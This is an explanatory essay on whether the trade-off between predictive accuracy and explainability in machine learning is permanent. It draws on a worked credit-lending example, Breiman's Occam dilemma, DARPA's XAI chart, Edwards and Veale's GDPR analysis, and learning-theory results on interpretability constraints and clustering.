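# Is the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in machine learning permanent?

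## Accuracy, explainability and the claim that one costs the other

In machine learning, an algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a model, which is a rule or formula that turns the facts of a new case into a prediction. Accuracy is how well the model predicts cases outside the data it learned from. Explainability is an umbrella term for how far people can get a true and usable account of why the model gives its outputs. A bank wants accuracy, while a refused applicant, a regulator or a doctor tends to want an explanation too. Many researchers believe that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, so getting more of one quality means giving up some of the other. This belief is at least 25 years old, and researchers still disagree about whether it describes something lasting or only the methods of its day.

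### A lender with two models

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default, or fail to repay. It has a table of 10,000 past applicants, with a row for each person, a column for each fact in the credit file, and a last column recording whether the person defaulted. The lender's analysts give the algorithm 8,000 rows as training data and keep back the other 2,000 as test data. They then run the resulting model on the test rows and compare its predictions with what happened. They need the split because a flexible enough model can memorise its training rows and predict them perfectly, yet fail on new applicants.

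The simplest score is accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of test rows that the model gets right. It misleads when one outcome is rare. If one applicant in ten defaults, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 90 percent of the time. So analysts also report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. If two defaulters get risks of 0.7 and 0.4 and two repayers get 0.5 and 0.1, the model orders three of the four defaulter-repayer pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model that predicts repayment for everybody gives them all the same rank, so its AUC is also 0.5.

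Now let the analysts train two models. One of them is a points score with four lines (the numbers here are invented):

| Fact in the credit file | Points |
|---|---|
| Any account ever 60 or more days late | 3 |
| Card balances above half of the credit limit | 2 |
| Oldest account less than two years old | 2 |
| Three or more credit inquiries in the last six months | 1 |

A score of four points or more means "will default". An applicant with one old late payment, balances at 70 percent of her limit, a nine-year-old account and one recent inquiry gets 3 + 2 = 5, so the lender refuses her. She can check the sum and see that paying her balances down below half the limit would lower her score to 3 and get her the loan.

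The other model is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of many models, in this case 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. The algorithm grows each tree on its own random sample of the training rows and considers only a few randomly chosen columns at each branching, so the trees differ. For the same applicant, 340 trees predict "default" and 160 predict "repay", so the ensemble predicts default by majority vote. The points score makes the same prediction, but the ensemble has no single line she can point to. Her late payment matters in some trees and not in others, often only in combination with something else. A full account of her refusal would include 6,000 questions, at a dozen per tree.

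The points score is an interpretable model because a person can follow the model's own computation. The ensemble's computation is too complex for a person to follow, so the ensemble is an opaque model, or black box.

*What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, a set of slides by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, compares opaque and interpretable models from a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The data covered about 10,000 loan applicants, with 23 facts about each. The best accuracy from an opaque model was 73 percent, and the best AUC was 0.80. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model that combines ten small subscores into one final score, and it reached 73.8 percent and 0.806. IBM's entry, which consisted of six questions, reached 71.8 percent accuracy but an AUC of only 0.62, so a lender who looked at accuracy alone would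 have missed most of the difference between the two entries. This is one dataset, as described by one of the competitors, and it can't settle anything general. But it does mean that any loss of accuracy from interpretability should be measured, and that on some tasks there may be none.

### Three things that people call explainability

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "explainability" to mean a property of a model, an explanation added to a model, and a person's understanding of a model.

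An interpretable model, such as a points score, is easy to follow and serves as its own explanation, so the explanation can't be wrong about the model. What counts as easy to follow depends on the field, so Rudin (2018) declines to give an all-purpose definition of interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She also counts secret formulas as black boxes. Secrecy is separate from complexity, since a company can keep even a four-line score secret.

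A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model produced after training, usually with a second, simpler model. The lender could keep its 500 trees, fit a short formula that imitates their output, and tell the applicant that her late payment weighed most and her balances next. The formula's fidelity is how closely it matches what the trees do. Some mismatch is almost unavoidable because, as Rudin points out, a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model.

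A loan applicant may not understand a lender's explanation even when it is faithful to the model, so only tests on people can show whether an explanation has worked. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a letter saying that the bank refused a loan because "income" was below 40,000 and "character" was too low. This explanation is short and may be faithful to the model, but it tells the applicant little unless she knows what the bank means by "character".

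The claimed trade-off between accuracy and explainability means something different in each case, and most statements of it don't specify which case they are about. If the lender insists on an interpretable model, any loss of accuracy would mean more bad loans and more good customers refused. If it adds a post-hoc explanation, accuracy stays the same because the trees are unchanged, but the explanation may describe them falsely. There is no obvious reason why the applicant's understanding should rise or fall with accuracy.

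### Breiman's Occam dilemma

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), the best-known early statement of the trade-off, is about models that people can follow. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, used the essay to attack his own profession. He estimated that 98 percent of statisticians began by assuming a formula for how nature had produced the data, typically a weighted sum of the variables. They then drew conclusions from the weights, often without checking how well the formula predicted. He wanted them to judge models by their accuracy on held-out data and to use whatever algorithm did best.

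Breiman, who had helped to invent the modern decision tree, acknowledged that the more accurate models were harder to interpret. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. After he showed Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials, he overheard one say he had always known about the slow district that one branch singled out. Random forests, ensembles of the kind that the lender trained, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His evidence on prediction was a comparison on ten datasets. On images of handwritten digits, a single tree misclassified 17.1 percent of the test cases and a forest 6.2 percent. On a table of letter shapes, the errors were 12.4 and 3.4 percent. On a diabetes dataset the forest hardly helped, with an error of 24.2 percent against the tree's 25.3.

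From this he drew what he called the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that prefers the simpler of two explanations: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." People often quote that line but tend to leave out his advice, which was to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works. Two sections later he called the choice between accuracy and interpretability the wrong question, because the point of a model is to provide reliable information about the world, and it need not be simple to do that.

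Breiman's main example was a table of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability and which doctors know how to read, reduced the error to 17.4 percent, and a forest reduced it to 12.3. Breiman then used each model to find which variables mattered. Based on the regression's weights, he identified variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9 percent, worse than predicting survival for everyone. For the forest, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among held-out patients and recorded how much the error grew. He identified variables 12 and 17 this way, and a forest with either one alone had an error of 14.3 percent. So the regression was easier to read, but he found the more useful variables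 by probing the opaque forest from outside. Shuffling is a post-hoc explanation, though it wasn't called that. The dataset is tiny, however, and the difference between 17.4 and 12.3 percent is about eight patients.

Breiman qualified the dilemma with "generally" and made no claim about what later methods could do. His single trees all came from CART, a 1984 program he co-wrote, which chooses its branches by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that he took CART's failure to find a small and accurate tree as a sign that none existed. That seems fair on the evidence in Breiman's essay, since he compared forests only with the trees that people could grow at the time.

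### DARPA's chart

Fifteen years later, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, made the claim and illustrated it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a call for proposals dated 10 August 2016. In DARPA's account, early AI systems reasoned by logic over symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were brittle and expensive to build. The more successful methods that replaced them were harder to explain. DARPA wrote of an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It gave deep learning (neural networks with many layers) as an example of an accurate method that is hard to explain, and decision trees as an example of a clear but less accurate one.

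The chart appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides that the programme's manager, David Gunning, prepared for prospective bidders the next day. It plots "Prediction Accuracy" on the vertical axis against "Explainability" on the horizontal axis. Methods sit along a falling line, from deep learning at the upper left, through random forests and others, to decision trees at the lower right. Neither axis has a unit, and the chart is marked "notional". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reprinted the chart with "Learning Performance" on the vertical axis. It also softened the wording, from there "is" an inherent tension to there "seems to be" one.

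Rudin, who cites the call as the chart's source, describes the chart as a "fictional" depiction. She points out that it isn't based on any dataset and that no one has said what either axis measures. It is also unclear which algorithms a real version should compare. She doubts that anyone would think it fair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She adds that the chart seems to assume a fixed dataset, whereas working analysts look at their results, find mistakes in the data and try again, which is easier with a model they can understand.

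Gunning called the drawing "notional", which concedes that he had no data, so that criticism applies most to people who have since treated it as a finding. The lack of a measure of explainability is a more serious defect. DARPA admitted in the same call that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was itself a research challenge, and it planned to have an independent evaluator work out how to do it through experiments on users. So in 2016 people could place a method on the horizontal axis only by intuition. The axis also combines the senses of explainability that the lender had to keep separate. One of the strategies DARPA proposed to fund was "model induction", which means post-hoc explanation. If such an explanation makes the lender's 500 trees more explainable, adding one moves the ensemble to the right on the chart with no loss of accuracy; otherwise, the ensemble stays where it is.

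DARPA did not regard the trade-off as fixed. Its programme aimed to produce models that were easier to explain and still performed well, and Gunning's later slides marked "Today" and "Tomorrow" on the same two axes. In 2021, Turek's DARPA presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* described the methods on the chart as "circa 2016".

The disagreement continued after the programme ended, and Rossberg and colleagues still call the trade-off contentious. One view is that the complexity that helps a model predict well also makes it hard to interpret, so models simple enough to explain lose accuracy. The opposing view is that the trade-off makes sense in theory but seldom occurs in practice, so people should choose the more transparent model by default. The two sides leave open whether better methods can reduce the trade-off or even eliminate it, a question the chart raised but had no data to answer.

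## What Edwards and Veale argued

In the law article *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, and Michael Veale, a machine-learning specialist who was then a doctoral student, ask whether people in the European Union can demand an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them, and whether getting one would do them any good. They also make a few remarks on accuracy and explainability and praise some recent research on explanation. They never say that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is temporary, but a reader could infer it from these passages. That argument is worth assembling because it shows what would have to be true for the trade-off to go away.

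### The legal question

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, passed in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) asserted in a short workshop paper, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, that the GDPR gave people a right to have algorithmic decisions explained to them. The press took up the idea enthusiastically.

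Edwards and Veale replied that the right to an explanation is narrow and may not exist. Article 22 lets people object to decisions that a computer makes alone, but most systems with serious effects only advise a human, such as a judge. The words about obtaining an explanation appear in a recital, a passage that helps courts interpret a law but doesn't normally create duties. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they thought more useful, though another recital protects trade secrets. They then asked whether computer scientists could supply meaningful information even if the law clearly required it, and they discussed the trade-off in their answer.

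### What they say about the trade-off

On page 59, Edwards and Veale observe that explanations work best for tasks with only a few inputs, each of which pushes the prediction steadily up or down. They add that systems with more variables typically perform better, "so we may end up with a trade-off between performance and explicability". This differs from Breiman's dilemma because he compared simple and complex methods on the same columns of data, whereas they compare systems that use few columns with systems that use many. If the lender's points score had 400 lines instead of four, it would still be a plain sum, but no applicant could keep it in her head. A better algorithm would help only if a handful of the columns turned out to be enough.

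On page 64, Edwards and Veale write that machine-learning systems usually lose "internal interpretability" because of how they optimise for performance. This means that people can't read the model from inside. The phrase leaves open whether they could explain it from outside, which the article discusses next.

Edwards and Veale's strongest wording is on page 61, where they write that making an explanation easy for humans to follow "necessarily means diluting predictive performance". They are referring to the performance of the explanation, a simplified stand-in that predicts less well than the model it represents. Still, the word "necessarily" suggests they didn't expect every loss of performance from greater clarity to disappear soon.

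Edwards and Veale never say in their 67-page article whether the trade-off is temporary or permanent. They come closest in the introduction, where they suggest that the GDPR's rules on system design "may help produce both more useful and more explicable ML systems". This implies that usefulness and explicability can increase together, but a more useful system isn't necessarily more accurate, and the remark is about the effects of regulation.

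### The phrase "interim conclusion"

Edwards and Veale used the phrase "interim conclusion" in an early version of their abstract, which the University of Strathclyde's repository still displays. Of all their wording, this phrase could most easily be read as suggesting that the trade-off is temporary. They wrote that they were convinced that recent research on explanations "shows promise", but feared that the search for a right to an explanation in the GDPR might be "at best distracting". They posted the article online in May 2017 and revised it that December. In the abstract that the journal published, they replaced the phrase with "Based on our analysis".

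The phrase also appears twice in the published article. On page 23, it refers to Edwards and Veale's worry that lawmakers are creating rights to a kind of transparency that may be infeasible and may not meet people's needs. In the closing section, on page 81, they repeat the sentence from the early abstract with small changes. In both places the conclusion is about the legal right. It is interim because it comes partway through their argument, before they turn to other remedies such as the right to have data erased and compulsory impact assessments, so the word has nothing to do with how long the trade-off will last.

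What "shows promise" is research on explaining models. Someone can believe in that research and still expect the most accurate models to stay opaque. The temporary reading is therefore an inference by the reader, though their remarks do provide most of its premises:

1. Models are opaque because people trained them only to predict well.
2. Explanation is a separate problem, which people can work on without changing the model.
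3. Work on that problem is advancing.
4. So the present trade-off need not last.

### Did training for accuracy cause the opacity?

Edwards and Veale support the first premise when they say that designers of machine-learning models put predictive performance ahead of interpretability. They contrast these models with older rule-based systems, whose logic people wrote by hand. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) goes further and attributes the trade-off "largely" to developers having built most algorithms "with only accuracy in mind". If that's the whole cause, developers could remove the trade-off simply by making interpretability one of the goals of training. For example, the lender's analysts could ask for the most accurate score that has no more than five lines. The interpretable model that Rudin's team entered in the FICO competition suggests that this approach can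 work, at least on one table of credit data.

Goodman and Flaxman, by contrast, write that there is "of course" a trade-off between how interpretable a model is and its representational capacity, meaning the range of patterns it can express. Their examples range from linear models, which are easy to interpret but can capture only simple relationships, to support vector machines and Gaussian processes, which can fit very intricate patterns but are hard to interpret. On this account, a new training goal won't help if the pattern in the data is intricate, because any model simple enough to read will miss part of it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* quotes a similar warning from Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that demanding explanations might make a system reject a solution that can't be reduced to factors humans understand.

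The capacity account seems right as far as it goes, but the trade-off doesn't follow as readily as "of course" implies. Capacity is what a model *could* express, and a given task may not need much of it. If the risk of default simply rises with each late payment, a method that can fit more complex patterns has no advantage. So the two accounts predict different results. If training goals are the cause, adding interpretability as a goal should reduce accuracy only slightly on most tasks. If capacity is the cause, the loss should be greater on tasks with more intricate patterns. Testing this would require training both kinds of model and comparing them.

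Edwards and Veale also describe an obstacle unrelated to training goals or capacity. Sometimes the inputs themselves have no human meaning. They report that LinkedIn claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on every user. Many such variables are things like how long a person takes to click, or text that she types and then deletes. If the lender recorded how long applicants paused before pressing "submit", and long pauses predicted default, it could add a fifth line to the points score, with two points for a pause of more than four seconds. The applicant could check the sum as easily as before, but she would not know why the pause should count against her. Edwards and Veale ask whether people have the concepts to understand what matters in data like this.

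Edwards and Veale accept that some meaningless inputs become meaningful in combination. A single pixel means nothing to a person, but the brain takes in thousands of them at once when they form a picture. Words also carry a lot of meaning, so a job applicant could make sense of a display showing which words in her cover letter led to her rejection. Clicks and pauses have no such natural display. The first premise fails for these variables, because no change in how the lender trains its model would give them a meaning. The lender could leave them out, but its predictions will get worse if the variables carry information that no other column has.

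### Can explanation be a separate problem?

The idea that explanation is a problem of its own is older than most of the models in this debate. Edwards and Veale trace it to research on expert systems, the programs of hand-written rules that DARPA remembered as readable. From the late 1980s, researchers knew that printing a trace of the rules a program had applied didn't give people a meaningful explanation, especially non-experts. So they began to design the explanation separately from the reasoning, with one procedure to reach a decision and another to explain it.

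Edwards and Veale describe two ways to produce that account. *Decompositional* explanation works from the model's internal parts, such as the weights in a neural network or the branches in a tree. Regression suits this approach by design, and random forests can supply scores for how much each variable matters with little extra work, but deep networks need special methods. *Pedagogical* explanation queries the model from outside, by feeding in cases, recording the outputs and fitting a simpler model to them. For the refused applicant, the lender could make 1,000 copies of her row with small changes to the facts, run them all through its 500 trees, and summarise which changes tended to turn "default" into "repay". LIME, a well-known tool from 2016, works roughly like this.

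Edwards and Veale liked the pedagogical approach partly because it doesn't require anyone to see inside the model, so a company has less excuse to refuse explanations on grounds of trade secrecy. If a firm lets outsiders query its model over the internet, they might be able to build explanations without its permission. Companies worry that a rival could use the explanations to rebuild the model, but most pedagogical explanations cover only one person and cases like theirs, so any copy would work only for similar people.

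This approach preserves accuracy by leaving the model unchanged, so the lender's 500 trees stay just as hard to follow. If the trade-off is between accuracy and a person's ability to follow the model, a separate explanation doesn't reduce it, which weakens the case that the trade-off is temporary. The argument uses "explainability" in two senses, since its first premise is about why models are hard to read and its second is about descriptions of models that remain hard to read.

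Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, think such descriptions are worse than no answer. They call explainable AI, meaning explanation after the fact, "fool's gold", and in the published version they call the algorithms that produce it "insincere-by-design". They prefer interpretable models where these are appropriate, and they accept that in medicine and elsewhere this will sometimes mean a less accurate system. "Insincere" seems too harsh for a lender that tells applicants how often its summary agrees with the trees. But their main point stands. If a regulator wanted a model that people can follow and the lender supplies a summary of one that they can't, the trade-off remains and is harder to see.

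### Is research on explanation advancing?

Edwards and Veale are most hopeful about what they call *subject-centric* explanations, which computer scientists call local explanations. These start from one case, real or invented, and describe how the model behaves near it. A *model-centric* explanation covers the whole system, including its purpose, training data, error rates and rough overall logic. Edwards and Veale doubt that a model-centric explanation can describe a complex model well enough, because the number of possible combinations of inputs multiplies with every variable. The FICO data had 23 facts per applicant. Even if each were only a yes or a no, a model-centric explanation would have to cover more than eight million kinds of applicant. A subject-centric explanation only has to cover applicants who resemble the person asking.

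They distinguish four kinds of local explanation (the answers here are invented):

| Kind | What the applicant asks | What the lender might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based | What change in my data would have changed the decision? | Balances below half of your limit |
| Case-based | Which past cases are most like mine? | These five people, four of whom defaulted |
| Demographic-based | What are the people like who got the same result? | Most had opened their first account within two years |
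| Performance-based | How sure is the model about me, and how often is it wrong about people like me? | It is wrong about one in three of them |

The lender could give any of these answers without retraining its 500 trees, but they differ a lot in what the applicant can do with them. The sensitivity-based answer gives her something to change, while the performance-based one gives her a reason to ask for a human review. A sensitivity-based answer can still be unsatisfying. Edwards and Veale illustrate this with a diagram of a model with two variables and two refused applicants. One applicant mainly needs to raise a single variable. The other sits in a small pocket of refusals and could get out by moving either variable up or down, so she is likely to wonder why the pocket exists, which a description of the model near her own case can't explain.

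Their experimental evidence for local explanations comes from a 1987 experiment by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, who tested explanations in a computer-assisted search task. Edwards and Veale report that explanations tied to the user's own case were far more effective than general ones at helping people complete tasks. The experimenters gave both groups the same amount of information, which was unusual and makes the result more convincing, since the better group didn't simply know more. The result is decent evidence that the form of an explanation matters to the people who use it. But the experiment didn't compare an accurate opaque model with a clear one, so it isn't evidence that accuracy and clarity are converging. It is also decades older than the systems that Edwards and Veale were worried about.

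Edwards and Veale also worry that simple explanations may be worst for the people with the most reason to ask for them. A simple explanation smooths over unusual cases, much as a trend line through a scatter of points misses the ones far from it. The people who ask for explanations tend to be those whose results surprised them, and Edwards and Veale think these people are more likely than average to have unusual data, which makes them "weirdos" to the system.

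Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the lender's simple formula agrees with its 500 trees on 1,900 of the 2,000 test applicants. If the 100 disagreements are scattered at random, an applicant who asks for an explanation has a one in 20 chance of getting one that doesn't match her decision. But if 80 of the disagreements fall among 200 applicants with unusual files, that chance rises to two in five for an applicant in this group. The lender can still truthfully advertise a formula that agrees with its model 95 percent of the time. Edwards and Veale admitted in 2017 that nobody had done the research to show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

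The third premise still holds, but it supports only the modest conclusion that progress of this kind could give more people a useful account of an opaque model without making the model less accurate. That would end the trade-off only if a useful account were all that anybody wanted, and Babic and Cohen clearly want more.

### Why would anyone use the opaque model?

Edwards and Veale ask twice why anyone would use an opaque system if a more interpretable one existed with exactly the same predictive performance. They first ask this on page 61, to show that simple explanations must lose something. Rudin makes the same point about perfectly faithful explanations, and it is sound when a company already has the simple model.

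As a general argument, it is much weaker. It would let anyone conclude from the popularity of opaque models that no equally accurate clear ones exist. That follows only if people look for clear models and adopt them when they find them. Rudin, who calls a necessary trade-off a "myth", thinks that many researchers don't look. In a passage quoted by The Next Web (2020), she writes that belief in the trade-off has led many of them "to forgo the attempt to produce an interpretable model". She adds that researchers now learn deep learning but not how to build interpretable models, so even those who want to try may not know how. If she is right, the belief sustains itself, because few people build good interpretable models and so few come across one that matches a black box.

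"Existed" could mean that somebody has already built the model, or only that somebody could build it. As Rudin objected to Breiman, failing to find a small and accurate tree doesn't show that nobody could find one. A company with a deadline and a working random forest has little reason to put more effort into the search.

Some companies also have a reason to prefer opaque models. Edwards and Veale note that developers worry about disclosing trade secrets. The lender's points score is so simple that a rival who saw it could use it immediately. Disclosure is much less of a risk with 500 trees, since even a customer who understood one decision would know very little about the rest. So a lender might keep the trees even if the score predicted just as well.

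*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* reports that some users choose models that are easy to explain over ones that perform better. It cites a 2018 Institute of International Finance report that lists explainability as one reason banks hadn't adopted better AI systems for detecting criminal money transfers. By one estimate, these transfers amount to 1 or 2 percent of world GDP, and the authorities seize less than 1 percent of them. The demand for explanation may do a lot of social harm in this case, although the figures only show how badly the existing controls work, not how much a better model would catch.

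So the model a company uses is weak evidence about which others were possible. Edwards and Veale's question is more useful as a request for anyone proposing an opaque model to say which clear models they tried and how much less accurate those were.

### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale doubted that explanations would do most people much good, even if the lender could give every refused applicant a true and readable one without losing any accuracy. They compared explanations to consent on the internet. People tick a box to accept a privacy policy that they haven't read and can't negotiate, and the company then uses the tick to justify what it does with their data. Edwards and Veale feared that explanations would become the same kind of formality, and they called this danger the "transparency fallacy". Most people don't have the time, money or expertise to use an explanation, and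 those who make the effort may find that they have no power to change anything.

In several of the best-known disputes about algorithms, people weren't seeking an explanation. Mr Costeja González went to the EU's highest court to make Google remove a link to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He won, and apparently never cared why the search algorithm ranked the page so highly. Latanya Sweeney, a researcher at Harvard, searched for 2,184 names on two websites. On one of them, names that suggested a black person were 25 percent more likely to bring up an advertisement hinting at an arrest record. An explanation of any single advertisement probably wouldn't have revealed this, because the pattern only appears when someone compares many searches.

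Edwards and Veale accept that an explanation might help a person overturn a refusal of credit, or a wrongful denial of bail or welfare. The applicant with the points score, for example, learns that paying down her card balances would get her the loan. But the explanation helps her because she can change her balances and the lender will honour the new score. If the reason given had been the age of her oldest account, she could only have waited.

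In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale were more optimistic about the technology than they had been in 2017, but not about the remedy. They wrote that meaningful information about an algorithm's logic is "more technically possible than commonly thought", and that it was increasingly possible to estimate how much each factor weighed in a single decision. A French law of 2016 already required public bodies to disclose such weights on request, where appropriate. Edwards and Veale warned that the weights might still be no help when the inputs don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, or when nobody can feasibly add an explanation facility to an old system. They didn't discuss the trade-off with accuracy in this paper, so they neither confirmed nor withdrew what they had written in 2017.

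The third premise had therefore become stronger, yet Edwards and Veale say in the preprint that this progress "exacerbates" the transparency fallacy. In the journal abstract, they say more cautiously that it "risks" one. Their reasoning seems to be that once a right produces real explanations, lawmakers can believe they have solved the problem, which nobody would believe of a right that plainly can't work. Yet the weights in one person's case may not show that a system is biased, since most bias is unintended and may be visible only across all of the system's users.

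For that reason, Edwards and Veale put more hope in remedies that don't depend on the individual. They wanted companies to assess a system's risks before using it, and organisations to bring complaints on behalf of groups. They also proposed secure repositories where outsiders could examine a system's data and models. An auditor with that access could run thousands of invented applicants through the lender's 500 trees and compare the groups' refusal rates, without following the steps in any of the trees.

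## What it would mean for the trade-off to be permanent

The claim that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is permanent could mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others. Most of the five concern the accuracy gap, which is how much more accurate the best available model is than the best available interpretable model on the same task.

| Source of permanence | The claim | What would count against it |
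|---|---|---|
| Logic | Requiring an interpretable model always lowers accuracy | One task on which an interpretable model ties with the best |
| A theorem | Models of one particular form must do badly on some data | Nothing, for that form, but people can choose another |
| The data | The pattern in some tasks has no short and accurate description | Finding such a description for the task in question |
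| Human understanding | Accurate models contain more than a person can take in | A way to put them into concepts that people can follow |
| Cost | A good interpretable model may exist, but it costs too much to find or use | Cheaper methods, or more at stake |

### Why logic allows a tie

Suppose the lender lists every model it could possibly use and marks the ones that its applicants could follow. The best model on the whole list must be at least as accurate as the best marked model, because the whole list includes the marked ones. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this as an inequality. If *H* is the set of all models under consideration and *H*-int is the set of interpretable ones, then

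lowest error in *H* ≤ lowest error in *H*-int,

where a model's error is the chance that it gets a new case wrong. The sign is "less than or equal to", so a tie is possible. If the best model on the lender's list happens to be a points score, insisting on a model that people can follow costs no accuracy at all. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) makes the same point by saying that the trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. (Researchers call the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set.) So the trade-off isn't permanent by logic. Logic only prevents the best interpretable model from beating the best model of any kind.

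Dziugaite and colleagues derive this inequality without defining interpretability, which they thought nobody had done to general satisfaction. They treat it as a constraint, meaning that somebody decides which models are acceptable and the algorithm must choose among those. The acceptable models could be decision trees below a certain depth, neural networks whose highlighted image regions look sensible to a group of people, or even opaque models that a simple formula imitates closely. The inequality holds in every case. It would also hold if the lender accepted only models whose names began with "A", so it doesn't depend on anything specific to interpretability. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this, and reply that whatever follows from constraining a learning algorithm also follows from requiring interpretability, as long as the requirement works as a constraint.

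### How more data can reverse the result

In the FICO competition, Rudin's interpretable model scored slightly higher than the best opaque one. This is consistent with the inequality, which is about the best model on the list. The lender doesn't know which model that is and has to choose one using a limited sample of past applicants.

A chosen model's error therefore has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error any model in the class could achieve. Estimation error is the extra error from using a sample to pick the model. A large class usually has a lower approximation error because it can express more patterns, but it also contains more models that fit the sample only by coincidence, and the algorithm may pick one of them.

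Suppose the best of all models would be wrong about 10 percent of applicants and the best interpretable model about 11 percent. Suppose also that, with 500 training rows, estimation error adds 5 points for the full class and 1 point for the interpretable class, and that both additions shrink with the square root of the number of rows. (These numbers are invented.)

| Training rows | Error when choosing from all models | Error when choosing from interpretable models |
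|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 + 5 = 15% | 11 + 1 = 12% |
| 8,000 | 10 + 1.25 = 11.25% | 11 + 0.25 = 11.25% |
| 50,000 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5% | 11 + 0.1 = 11.1% |

With 500 rows, the lender gets a more accurate model by requiring one that people can follow. With 8,000 rows the requirement doesn't affect accuracy, and with 50,000 rows it lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. The type of applicant and the methods are the same in each case. The two camps that *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) still describes could each find support by testing lenders of different sizes.

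Dziugaite and colleagues show that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can arise in this way. Their limit on estimation error depends on the VC dimension of a class of models, which measures the class's flexibility as the size of the largest set of cases its models can label in every possible way. The rule "default if balances are above *x* percent of the limit" has a VC dimension of 1. By choosing *x*, the lender can label any single applicant either way, but of two applicants, it can't label the one with lower balances a defaulter and the other a repayer. The interpretable models are a subset of the full set, so their VC dimension can't be higher, and neither can their worst-case estimation error.

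In practice the advantage can be smaller than this suggests, or absent, because a flexible class may do far better than its worst case. When the best model in the full class is nearly perfect, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to the number of rows rather than to its square root. Take 10,000 rows, a full class with a flexibility of 100 and an interpretable class with a flexibility of 25. Ignoring constants, the square-root formula gives worst-case estimation errors of 10 points for the full class and 5 for the interpretable one. At the faster rate, the full class's figure drops to 1 point. If the interpretable class has no nearly perfect model and stays at the slower rate, its estimation error is now the larger of the two, even though it is simpler.

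The example also gives "permanent" a fairly precise meaning. With unlimited data both estimation errors vanish, leaving a gap of one percentage point, between 10 and 11 percent. More data will never close that gap as long as the lender's list of interpretable models stays the same. The trade-off may not fade with time, because time usually brings more data, which here helps the opaque models. A new kind of interpretable model could close the gap if its error with unlimited data were lower.

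The theory requires each model to be classed as either interpretable or not, for everyone, without looking at the training data. It therefore doesn't cover the analysts Rudin describes, who revise their data after seeing the results. Dziugaite and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem, so their analysis doesn't capture one of the main benefits Rudin claims for interpretable models.

### A price that mathematicians have proved

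For some kinds of model, mathematicians have proved that requiring readability must worsen performance on some datasets. The clearest example is clustering, which sorts cases into groups without any known outcomes to learn from. Suppose the lender wants to sort its customers into ten groups and design a product for each. In the version called k-medians, the algorithm chooses *k* centres (here, ten) and assigns each customer to one of them. It measures the distance between a customer and their centre by adding up the differences in each column of the data. It then adds up these distances for all customers, and a lower total means tighter groups.

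The borders of the tightest groups may depend on many columns at once, which makes the groups hard to describe. A tree of threshold cuts is easier to read. Each cut splits the data by whether one column is above some value, and each leaf is one group. A tree with ten groups needs only nine cuts, so it uses at most nine columns, even if the table has thousands. The "price of explainability" is the worst-case ratio, over all possible datasets, between the total distance for the best tree and the total distance for the best grouping of any kind.

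Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that this price is at most 1 + *H*(*k*−1) for *k* groups, where *H*(*k*−1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k*−1). The bound is about 3.83 for ten groups and 6.18 for 100. They proved it for a simple method called Random Thresholds, which starts from a good unrestricted grouping and makes random cuts, keeping those that separate at least two centres, until every centre has its own leaf.

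An example with one customer shows where the formula comes from. Suppose her own centre is 1 unit away in one column and another centre is 99 units away in a different column. A random cut between the two centres has a 1 in 100 chance of separating her from her own centre, which leaves her with the centre 99 units away. Otherwise she stays 1 unit from her own. Her expected distance is 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.98, almost double what it was. If there are nine distant centres, each in its own column, every cut carries this risk. The expected increase in her distance is about 1/9 of a unit for the cut made while all nine remain, then 1/8 when eight remain, and so on up to 1. These increases add up to 2.83, and her original distance of 1 brings the total to 3.83.

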